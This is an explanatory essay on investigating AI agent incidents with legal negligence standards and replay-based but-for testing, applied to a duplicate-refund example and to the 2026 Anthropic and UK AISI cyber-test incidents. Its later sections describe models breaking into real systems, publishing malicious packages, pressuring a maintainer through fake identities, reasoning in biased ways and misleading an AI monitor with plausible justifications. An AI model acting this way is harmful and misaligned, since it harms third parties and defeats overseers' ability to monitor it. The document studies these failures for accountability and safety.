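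The higher the stakes, the more checking an action deserves. An agent that misreads a folder's name before listing its contents has done little wrong, but one that is unsure of the name before permanently deleting the folder should ask a person. The stakes should be judged by what the agent could foresee at the time. In the PocketOS case, the later recovery of the data reduced the harm but did not make the decision to delete any better. Likewise, Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

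Authority needs its own question because good information doesn't give an agent permission. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Nothing in the account suggests a broken tool or a false belief. Yao proposes four questions that an investigator can answer from the log:

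1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by being irreversible or by affecting third parties?

Agents often mistake a plausible request for an authorised one. Lia and Dipta planted messages in which somebody other than the user asked for a change to the task, such as a different recipient for a payment. The agent had the user's own instruction, so it had the information it needed to refuse. On average, the models still failed 42.2% of the tasks they had passed without such a message. Official instructions can themselves be false, as in some 2026 cyber tests where the agent was wrongly told it had no internet access. An agent may reasonably rely on such instructions until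 it meets evidence against them.

### A human professional, a typical model or a written rule

These questions establish the facts about a decision, but the investigator also needs a standard for how much care was enough. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, looks to the test that American courts apply to people. For an agent doing skilled work, the natural comparison is a careful human professional with the same tools, information and permissions. Such a person would look up a refund before sending it again.

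*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) uses a spill in a grocery store to show that "reasonable" is ambiguous. A reasonable time to clean it up could mean how long stores usually take or how long they ought to take. The legal standard depends partly on how long they ought to take, and the difference matters if an agent is judged against a typical current model. Typical frontier models check first when a reply is lost, so the careless refund fails that standard too. But the impossible return date was accepted in all 149 runs that included it, so a standard based on typical behaviour would excuse accepting it.

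Courts have faced the same difficulty with industries. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), some tugboats carried radios that would have warned of a storm and others did not. Judge Learned Hand held the owners of the boats without radios negligent, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Hurwitz and Lu draw the general rule that custom is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't define it. Similarly, how other models perform shows what was feasible, but widespread failure is a weak excuse when the contradiction was plainly visible.

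Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would call an AI negligent if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of work. He thinks comparing AI only with humans would set too low a standard for tasks at which AI can and should do better, and that many fields have too few AI systems to compare them only with one another. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents his test as a middle way between negligence and strict liability (liability without fault) that avoids having to examine how the system works.

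One objection to such a standard is that it gets stricter as models improve. Suppose people handle 80% of refunds and duplicate 10 in every 10,000, while agents handle the rest and duplicate 5. The combined rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 in 10,000, so an agent that duplicates 8 in 10,000 meets the standard. If agents later handle 80% of refunds and duplicate only 2 in 10,000, while people still duplicate 10, the combined rate falls to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The agent that duplicates 8 would then be negligent, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

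Diamantis regards this as a strength, since the law then demands more of AI as AI improves. The reply is persuasive, because the standard for tugboats, for example, should have risen once owners could buy radios. But it works only if the investigator uses the standard from the date of the decision, so that nobody has to meet a level of performance that didn't yet exist. The reply is weaker if cheap, careless agents become common, because the average would then fall and the standard would excuse more. The proposal is also limited for joint failures because it judges a system's record of harm, and an agent with an excellent record can still make a careless decision.

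Written operating rules avoid much of this uncertainty. A rule such as "never repeat a payment after a timeout without checking its status" exists before the incident, and anyone can compare it with the log. But rules have gaps and may cover the wrong thing, like the PocketOS rule about destructive git commands. In the cases Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, courts generally treated a company's internal standards as relevant evidence but not as decisive. Following a weak rule shouldn't excuse an agent that had obvious evidence of danger. Nor should an agent be blamed for a minor breach if it acted sensibly in a situation the rule's author hadn't foreseen.

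Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard sets a duty of care for developers rather than a test of the agent's decision. Developers would have to build four things into an agent: confirmation before high-risk actions, clear signs of uncertainty and sources, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. A court could verify these features without assessing the model's choice. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against actual judgments, and that users may get into the habit of approving every confirmation. An agent can make a careless choice within its permissions even with all four features, or choose well without any of them. The investigator should therefore use Yao's standard to judge the missing safeguards, and record the result separately from the finding on the decision.

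The best starting point for judging the decision itself is a written rule that was in force at the time and clearly covered the situation. If there was no such rule, the better default is to ask what a careful professional would have done, using how models of the time performed as evidence of what was possible. Reasonable investigators may still disagree about hard cases, such as Li's in-flight requests. Investigators should state in the finding which standard they used and its date, so that a reader who prefers another standard can apply it to the same facts.

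## Testing whether each factor was necessary: the but-for test by replay

After judging the decision, the investigator has to find out whether it made a difference to the harm. Tort law uses the but-for test for this: conduct is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have occurred without it. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, calls the test dominant and breaks it into four steps for a negligence case:

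1. Identify the injury.
2. Identify the conduct that the claimant calls negligent.
3. Imagine the same events with that conduct corrected just far enough to be non-negligent, and change nothing else.
4. Ask whether this correction would probably have prevented the injury.

"Probably" means more likely than not, and the claimant normally has to prove it.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In Robertson's example, a speeding driver hits a pedestrian and argues that he could not have stopped in time even at a safe speed. To test this, we should compare what happened with the same drive at a safe speed, rather than with no drive. If the driver is right, the speeding was not a but-for cause of the injury, although the driving was. Likewise, in the refund example, we should compare the resend with what would have happened if the agent had looked up the payment first, rather than if the shop had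 no agent.

A real breach of duty can fail the but-for test. In *Garrison v. Deschutes County* (2002), reprinted in CALI's *Negligence*, a man fell 14.5 feet onto a concrete slab at a rubbish transfer station. One of his claims was that the county should have posted a warning. But he and his wife knew the place and had talked about the danger of falling, so the Oregon Supreme Court held that no reasonable juror could find that a warning would have made a difference. People often complain after an incident that the prompt should have warned the agent. If someone adds the warning and the agent ignores it in the replay, the missing warning didn't cause the harm.

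Two factors can both pass the test, because it examines each one with the other still in place. The lost confirmation and the careless resend were both necessary for the double refund, so the test can't choose between them. Robertson quotes a treatise on this: "[n]othing is the result of a single cause in fact". It follows that proving one factor necessary does nothing to clear the other. (If either factor alone would have been enough, neither passes.)

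### From an imagined correction to a replay

A court has to imagine what would have happened if one factor had been corrected, because it can't rerun the events. An investigator can often rerun an agent with that correction, starting from the transcript and a restored copy of the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should have evidence from such a replay. Someone who only reads the finished transcript can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it.

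*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) distinguishes five ways to replay a run: replacing a tool's output, forcing an action, editing the earlier transcript, swapping the model, and resampling the same decision without changing anything. Testing a joint failure requires at least two of them. To test the fault, the investigator restores the run to the moment before the payment tool replies, replaces the timeout with a confirmation, and lets the same agent continue. To test the decision, the investigator keeps the timeout and corrects the agent's response to it.

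To test whether the tool fault was necessary, the investigator must remove it and hold constant the agent's decision rule, not the action it took. Here the rule is roughly "after a timeout, resend without checking", so the agent resent the refund because of the timeout. If the investigator forced it to resend even after a confirmation, the customer would get the money twice without any fault, and the lost confirmation would wrongly look irrelevant. The investigator doesn't need to write the rule down, because it stays the same as long as the model, the prompt and the harness do.

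Correcting the decision rule is harder because there are several ways to do it. Forcing a status check at the step where the agent went wrong changes the least, but the agent may make the same mistake at the next timeout. Adding an instruction to check first covers every timeout but may also change behaviour unrelated to payments. Software can enforce the check outside the model, as in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. Swapping in a more careful model changes so much that the result is weak evidence about this one decision. For a single incident, forcing the check at that step usually comes closest to changing nothing else.

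### The choice of replacement

The result also depends on what the investigator puts in place of the fault or the decision. In the refund example, four replacements are plausible:

| Replacement | Likely course of events | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmation instead of the timeout | The agent moves on, and the customer gets one refund | The lost confirmation was necessary |
| An error stating that the payment may have gone through and naming the status tool | Depends on the agent | Whether a more helpful error would have been enough |
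| A status check instead of the resend | The record shows "complete", and the customer gets one refund | The failure to check was necessary |
| A refusal to do anything more | The customer gets one refund, because the first one happened to go through | Only that some second payment was necessary |

Comparing the agent's decision with a refusal is a poor test of that decision. Almost any harmful action, even a perfectly careful one, counts as necessary for the harm when the alternative is doing nothing. A sensible standard also wouldn't require a refusal here, because the customer would have gone without a refund if the first payment had failed.

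Robertson's third step suggests a way to choose. The investigator should replace the faulty output with what the responsible people intended the tool to return, and change the decision only enough to meet the stated standard. Whether the tool should have returned a more helpful error is a separate question about a missing safeguard.

Li's sandbox tests show that the result can depend on which decision replaces the agent's. Li tested four models with and without a guard that forced them to verify before repeating an action. When only the reply had been lost, the guard cut duplicates from 9% to zero. When the original request was still in flight, duplicates did not fall (61% without the guard and 68% with it). A careless resend is therefore usually not a but-for cause of an in-flight duplicate if the standard requires only an immediate check, since the careful agent would have caused one too.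 It usually is a but-for cause if the standard requires asking a person before resending, since agents that never resent an in-flight request had duplicates in only 1% of 84 episodes. Letting every action carry an idempotency key also cut in-flight duplicates, from 61% to 9%. Each result is correct for its own comparison, so a finding that the decision "was necessary" has to specify the decision it was compared with.

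Small differences between replacements can matter as well. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore a simulated back office to the state before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of five "placebo" continuations, in which the agent's original action stays in place. In one run, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but failed the task because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed a single repair:

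- Nine rewrote the email, which raised the success rate by 60 or 80 points.
- Three had the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, for a gain of 20 or 60 points depending on the order.
- One changed the amount of the last refund, and success fell by 60 points.

These figures are rough because each is based on five continuations. Still, an investigator who had tried only the changed refund would have learned nothing about the email.

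### The four-cell table and the probability of necessity

Agents behave somewhat randomly, so one replay of each kind isn't enough. In an invented example, an investigator runs the refund task 200 times under each combination of the two factors and counts the runs in which the customer receives the money twice.

| | Careful decision rule | Poor decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmation arrives** | 2 of 200 (1%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
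| **Confirmation lost** | 8 of 200 (4%) | 162 of 200 (81%) |

The two factors together produce a duplicate in most runs, but either one alone produces few. The eight duplicates in the lower left might come from agents that checked the status and misread it.

The incident belongs in the lower right cell, where both factors were present. The remaining question is how likely it is that this particular duplicate would not have happened without, say, the lost confirmation. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity: the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the factor, given that both the factor and the harm did occur. Under two assumptions, it is

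PN = (P(harm with the factor) − P(harm without it)) / P(harm with the factor)

With the other factor kept as it was in the incident, the result is (0.81 − 0.02) / 0.81 ≈ 0.975 for the lost confirmation and (0.81 − 0.04) / 0.81 ≈ 0.951 for the poor decision rule.

Counting runs shows why the formula works. With both factors present, 162 of 200 runs end in a duplicate. With the confirmation restored, four still do. If a lost confirmation never prevents a duplicate, four of the 162 duplicates would have occurred without the fault, and the fault was necessary for the other 158. The probability that the fault was necessary for an incident drawn at random from the 162 is therefore 158/162, or 0.975. By the same reasoning, the decision rule was necessary for 154 of the 162.

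Both results are far above the 50% threshold for "more likely than not". Some courts have applied the same arithmetic to disease. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) cites litigation over silicone breast implants, where a federal court in California required evidence that exposure had at least doubled the risk. A doubled risk corresponds to a probability of necessity of 50%. In the refund example, the fault multiplies the risk by about 40, and the poor decision rule multiplies it by about 20.

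The two probabilities add up to 1.93, so they can't be shares of the harm. Shah describes the same effect. When a failure needs two bad steps, testing each while the other stays bad makes each look fully responsible. Dividing the harm into percentages takes a different calculation on the same table. Chance could easily produce the gap between 0.975 and 0.951, which comes from four harmful runs against eight, so the gap doesn't show that the fault was the bigger cause. Sampling error doesn't change the main finding, though, because the probabilities would still be about 0.93 and 0.90 if every rate were at the least favourable end of its 95% interval.

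A low rate of harm doesn't show that a factor was unnecessary either. If only 6 of 200 runs with both factors had produced a duplicate, and no runs had produced one with either factor removed, the estimate for each factor would be 1. Harm would then be unlikely in advance, but once it had happened, both factors would very probably have been necessary. Robertson similarly writes that factual cause in tort is always a question of attribution and never prediction.

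The formula's first assumption is no confounding, meaning that nothing else that affects the harm differs between runs with the factor and runs without it. This holds in a well-run replay because the investigator decides which runs get the fault, but it often fails in production logs. If timeouts cluster in busy hours, when the payment service also duplicates more payments by itself, an investigator comparing logged runs would attribute part of the busy hours' effect to the timeouts.

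The formula also assumes that the factor never prevents the harm. A timeout might prevent a duplicate refund, for example, by leading an agent to open the payment record and discover that a colleague had already issued the refund. Tian and Pearl show that without this assumption the formula gives only a lower bound. In the refund example, little precision is lost because the bounds are close to 1, and the investigator can report a value of at least 0.975 for the fault and at least 0.951 for the decision.

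The lower bound can be badly misleading when it pools different situations. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which exposure raises the risk from 10% to 40% in one half of a population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. Overall, the risk falls from 45% to 25%, so the pooled formula gives a lower bound of zero. Yet the exposure was necessary in at least 60% of the cases where harm followed it. An investigator should therefore replay the specific situation of the incident rather than average over many tasks.

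### How replay can mislead

Random sampling is the most common problem. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for steps whose replacement turns a failed run into a successful one, but some failed runs succeed on a second try with no replacement. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and kept the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Harm that disappears when the investigator has changed nothing is a sign of this problem. To account for it, the investigator can run equal numbers of changed and unchanged replays from the same point and compare how often harm occurs in each group.

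Randomness can also make an irrelevant step look important. Shah points out that resampling an early decision also resamples every decision after it, including the one that mattered. Shah's solution is to look for the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome. After that step, the run was already going to fail.

The environment has randomness of its own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, restored them, and let a fixed script continue from each. The restored states matched the saved ones exactly, but 9 of the 24 continuations diverged from the original run when the tool failure rate was 5%, and 20 diverged when it was 20%. The saved states did not include the current position in the random number sequence that determined which calls would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference.

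Comparing the five copies of each state would have missed this error, because they all started from the same wrong position and always agreed. Checking the final result would have missed it too, because the script retried until it succeeded, so the result never differed. The investigator should therefore compare restored runs with the original, step by step, before changing anything. Canale and Soulis do this by re-executing every recorded action and requiring each tool output to match exactly.

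Exact agreement may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of four comparable calls repeated its answer, while all 34 did on a server they controlled. With a hosted model, the investigator usually has to compare rates over many runs instead.

Simulated tools let investigators avoid sending real refunds, but a simulated service may return tidier errors than the real one, and the agent may respond to the difference. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) makes this point about errors from real operating systems and uses real files, databases and command-line processes, with faults that the experimenters switch on at known points. For payments, the nearest equivalent is a test account with the same provider, using the exact error text from the incident. If replays with both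 factors present rarely or never reproduce the behaviour in the log, the simulation may not match the real service closely enough. An investigator should also confirm that the planted fault took effect. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, a planted 15-second delay between agents changed the measured time by between −3 and +26 seconds, because the agents' own work varied so much.

The model may have changed since the incident, because providers often update a model while offering it under the same general name. Liu and colleagues found that the model names in their requests and responses matched, but without an identifier for the underlying system they couldn't rule out a change. If an update stops the model from repeating a careless decision, the tool fault can look like the only cause. When the unchanged controls no longer show the careless behaviour, the investigator should suspect an update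 before concluding that the incident was a fluke. A fixed model version is the best protection. If none is available, doing the four kinds of run in random order at least ensures that a change during the replays affects them all alike.

Earlier errors left in the transcript can hide the effect of a correction. Suppose the investigator changes the timeout to a confirmation but leaves in the agent's next sentence, "The payment failed, so I'll send it again." The agent may well act on that sentence and resend, which makes the lost confirmation look unnecessary to the harm. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a method with a related weakness. It changes one of a model's replies in an ordinary conversation, then replays the user's original later messages, which may no longer fit the changed reply. The opposite mismatch arises if the investigator removes an error from the transcript but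 leaves the damage it did in the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that the environment is then in a state that the corrected transcript would not have produced. The investigator can avoid both problems by restoring everything to a point before the fault and letting the agent generate the rest afresh.

Models sometimes notice edits to their own words. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted replies that contradicted a model's stable preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of them as not its own, depending on the method, and never disowned its real replies. It also often returned to its usual answer without identifying the edit. In some agent transcripts, it mentioned hidden formatting tags that the test software had added. If an investigator inserts a plan to check the status and the agent abandons it, the agent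 may therefore be reacting to the edit, and the replay may not show what would have happened if the agent had made that plan itself. Replacing a tool's output avoids editing the model's own words, but the investigator should still inspect the raw text for stray markers.

The last problem is that the replacement may be something the agent could never have produced. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to steer models away from blackmail in a test scenario by adding sentences to their written reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point, and in some cases they eliminated blackmail. Models also tended to restate ideas that the researchers had removed. A handwritten thought such as "I should check first" may therefore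 fail to prevent the resend even if the agent's own decision to check would have prevented it.

To reduce this risk, the investigator can run the agent many times from the timeout and use the runs in which it checks the status unprompted. If it never does, the investigator can force the check as an actual tool call, so that the agent continues from a real result rather than a sentence it may ignore. In that case, the finding means that a careful agent would have avoided the loss, which is the relevant question in tort law, but not that this model would ever have chosen to check.

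## How replay changed the findings on the 2026 cyber-test incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had noticed.

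Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On 9 September, after replaying parts of the runs, the company revised that judgement and found serious fault with the models' decisions. Its account of the connection hadn't changed, so the revision came from a closer look at the decisions.

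### The July finding

In July, Anthropic at least considered what the models could have known. The prompt ruled out internet access, the task was to attack something, and test networks often contain realistic details, so such details weren't clear evidence that a target was real. Anthropic concluded that the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones.

The evidence for what the models believed was questionable because it came mostly from their own written reasoning. Some facts in the July post also fitted its conclusion badly. In one incident, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded again that everything was simulated, partly because the system date was in 2026, which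 was the correct year. Anthropic added that a human participant who went to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just an exercise. The decision already looked poor in July by the standard of a careful professional.

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed a failure of operational security and two problems in the models. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), calls these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs and four models.

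### Replaying the Mythos 5 run

Anthropic first tested whether the model could have recognised the evidence. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, by itself, and asked whether the output indicated a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. Anthropic found only three cases, about 1%, in which the model's reasoning during the run clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet. The reasoning described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

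Not all of this gap is evidence against the model. The copies had to answer the question, while the model in the run could skip it. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt that falsely said there was no internet access, so that prompt, rather than biased reasoning, may explain part of the difference.

A second experiment helps to separate the two causes because it left the prompt in place. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had settled on publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, so the false prompt hadn't made the danger impossible to recognise. The share then fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package, around the 1,400th action.

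In the remaining experiments, Anthropic tested what would have changed the model's behaviour by editing the transcript shortly before an important step and letting the model continue from there.

| Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs that the system was real, added as the model was about to commit to its plan | The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from 11%, but acted outside the test environment about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
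| One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | The model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| A reminder, as the latest message, that only systems named in the task were in scope | The model stopped at once in 90% of continuations |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40% |
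| No reminder | The model never stopped |

The first two rows support different conclusions about whether the model's mistaken picture of its situation was necessary for the harm. Making the environment look more real would probably not have prevented the upload, but telling the model outright that it was on the real internet probably would have, at least by that route. The result depends on what the investigator substitutes, as with the duplicate refund. The natural substitute for a false statement is a true one, so the false prompt probably passes the but-for test here.

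None of the prompts said which systems were in scope, and in July Anthropic thought that Claude would probably never have used the internet if they had included this safeguard. That is now less certain, because the reminder in the replays lost more than half its effect within three turns, and a prompt comes hundreds of actions before the harm. But the model was already pursuing its plan when it got the reminder, and a rule given at the start might have kept it from forming the plan.

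Later simulated exercises give some evidence on this, because they could be solved only by going outside a stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic warns that this rate is probably too high, since the AI system running the exercises was trying to provoke misbehaviour. The environments were also simulated, so a model that called them fake was correct.

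The edited replays have limits too, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. Inserted text and simulated tool outputs can't reproduce the original environment exactly. AI graders classified the results, and people couldn't check them all. Each replay also began partway through the run, so the model may have just continued harmful behaviour already in the transcript.

This last limit may not explain why signs of reality made so little difference. Anthropic ran the same test from an earlier point, when the model was only exploring and hadn't yet done anything harmful, and again found no clear effect on its actions.

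### Stated beliefs as evidence

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its experiments show that such statements can change with the questioning. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model had conceded some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing anyway. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

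A better test is to change the model's stated belief and see whether its actions change too. In this test, Mythos 5 wrote far more often that the target might be real but acted much as before, so its statements that the environment was simulated probably don't explain why it kept going.

A model's plausible reasoning can mislead both AI monitors and human investigators. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the activity was permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Human investigators could guard against this by reading the actions and tool outputs before the model's explanation of them.

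Anthropic tried to determine whether the model knew it was on the real internet, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. Of 234 actions whose reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 showed some sign of "this is real" in the tool's output. But the tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. The finding on the model's decision doesn't depend on this result, because the standard is what the agent could have known. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that the internet was real and, according to Anthropic, never systematically tested whether it was.

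### The same fault with other models

The other models were connected to the internet through the same kind of mistake, but their decisions went wrong in different ways.

An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It investigated at length whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and attacked an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised the company as real and stopped. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this single run as a sign that more advanced models respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original stop may have been luck.

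This model's stated beliefs did affect its actions. It never stopped when the company's name was fictitious, but it always stopped when its reasoning began with an inserted statement that the target was real. When Anthropic added a command for ending the task without penalty, the model also gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. For this model, the lack of such a command was probably a but-for cause of the attack.

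Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name nearly matched the fictional one. The model was wrong about whether it had permission to access the company's systems, and further evidence that the company was real did not correct that error. It engaged with the systems in 69% of replays without the evidence and 67% with it. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading rather than altering or attacking anything. A firmer note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

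The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but another misconfiguration prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times and broke into a third party's system during the run. The break-in might well not have happened if the model had been able to abort, but Anthropic didn't replay this run and has assessed it only briefly.

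Anthropic also put other models in Mythos 5's place, just before it committed to its plan, and let each take one turn. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of cases, several older models in 53% to 67%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. One turn in the middle of another model's transcript is weak evidence of how a model would have handled the whole exercise, but the results suggest that a better decision was feasible at that point, with the same false prompt and open connection.

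### What changed in the finding

The open connection remained a necessary cause, because without it no model in these tests could have reached a real organisation. In September, Anthropic still believed that isolating the test environments would have prevented the incidents, and it called the configuration error their "proximate cause". The verdict on the models' decisions did change, from "arguably reasonable" to biased and reckless.

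A fault in the environment and a poor decision by the model can both be necessary for an incident to happen. The July wording made this harder to see, because calling an incident "closer to" one kind of failure than another suggests that the more the environment was to blame, the less the model was. The September finding also did not make anyone less responsible for leaving the connection open.

Anthropic also traced the poor decision to a choice it had made in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now regards leaving out those tasks as a mistake.

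To test this, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with more tasks of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, the copy averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. Because this test replayed the training and not the incident, it makes the training choice a plausible contributor to the model's bias but can't show that the copy would have refused to publish the package.

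### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models on a cybersecurity exercise 122 times and found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

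Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44.

AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions. The connection was again a necessary cause, but it wasn't an environmental fault in the sense used here, because AISI intended it. The missing safeguards were limits on what the agents could reach and live monitoring of the runs. AISI admits that it accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as capabilities grew.

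In a number of runs, however, a misconfigured prompt wrongly implied that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, but that the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the rule-breaking, because in some runs an agent broke the rules even with the correct instructions. The faulty prompt therefore can't have been a necessary cause in those runs.

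How much the faulty prompt contributed overall is harder to say, because AISI's report doesn't give the number of runs with and without it. Those counts could change the finding completely. Suppose 40 of the 122 runs had the faulty prompt, including 8 of the 10 harmful runs. The rate of harm would then be 20% with the fault and 2.4% without it, and the probability that the fault was necessary for the harm in a run that had both would be about 0.88. If 80 runs had the faulty prompt, including only 7 of the harmful ones, the rates would be 8.8% and 7.1%, and the probability would fall to about 0.18. Even the true counts would have to be interpreted carefully, because the runs also differed in model and simulated network.

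The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets with open internet access and no filters. His criticism of the set-up is fair, but the set-up wasn't the whole cause, since 112 runs with the same access ended without any unsanctioned action. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, observes that nobody was monitoring the tests in either the Anthropic or the AISI incidents, though some connections were accidental and others deliberate.

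The AISI case also weakens the excuse that the model acted as it did in Anthropic's incidents because its prompt falsely said it had no internet access. The system prompt AISI has published doesn't say that, yet Mythos 5 again acted against real people and again described them as part of the exercise. The model didn't need a false prompt to behave this way, though the one in Anthropic's test may have been necessary for the harm there.

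### The October replications

AISI and Anthropic each published a further study of this incident on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run from a summary of the agent's earlier work. (Such summaries replace the full transcript when a long run no longer fits in the model's input.) The researchers first corrected the original summary, which had misleadingly called real people "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real outsider and not an authorised target, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

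With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack, and did so in all 25 continuations that included all 16 clarifications. Only adding a section that explicitly forbade the attack made a large difference, and even then the model continued in 3 of 25. The misleading word "personas" therefore wasn't necessary for the model to continue the attack.

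This resembles Anthropic's result with the package, where the model changed what it said in response to indirect evidence and what it did in response to a blunt statement. The effect may have been inflated because the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, which gave the model contradictory notes. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that scope instructions would often come in a prompt rather than in such a summary.

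They also asked the models whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in the answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would have supported both conclusions. As the attack continued, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. But when another model assessed the new evidence in 25 runs, it judged that the evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and towards a link in only one.

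In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, a later version. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagree on why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have behaved better because of improved training, the explanation Anthropic had favoured in September, or because they more often realise that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't separate the two explanations. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models did so much more often.

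The disagreement matters to an investigator who wants to use a newer model as a stand-in for a careful agent. If that model holds back only because it suspects a test, the replay is weak evidence of what it would have done in the original incident. Rates are also hard to compare between studies. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, far above AISI's figures, but Anthropic used different scenarios and counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity.

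### Investigators with an interest in the finding

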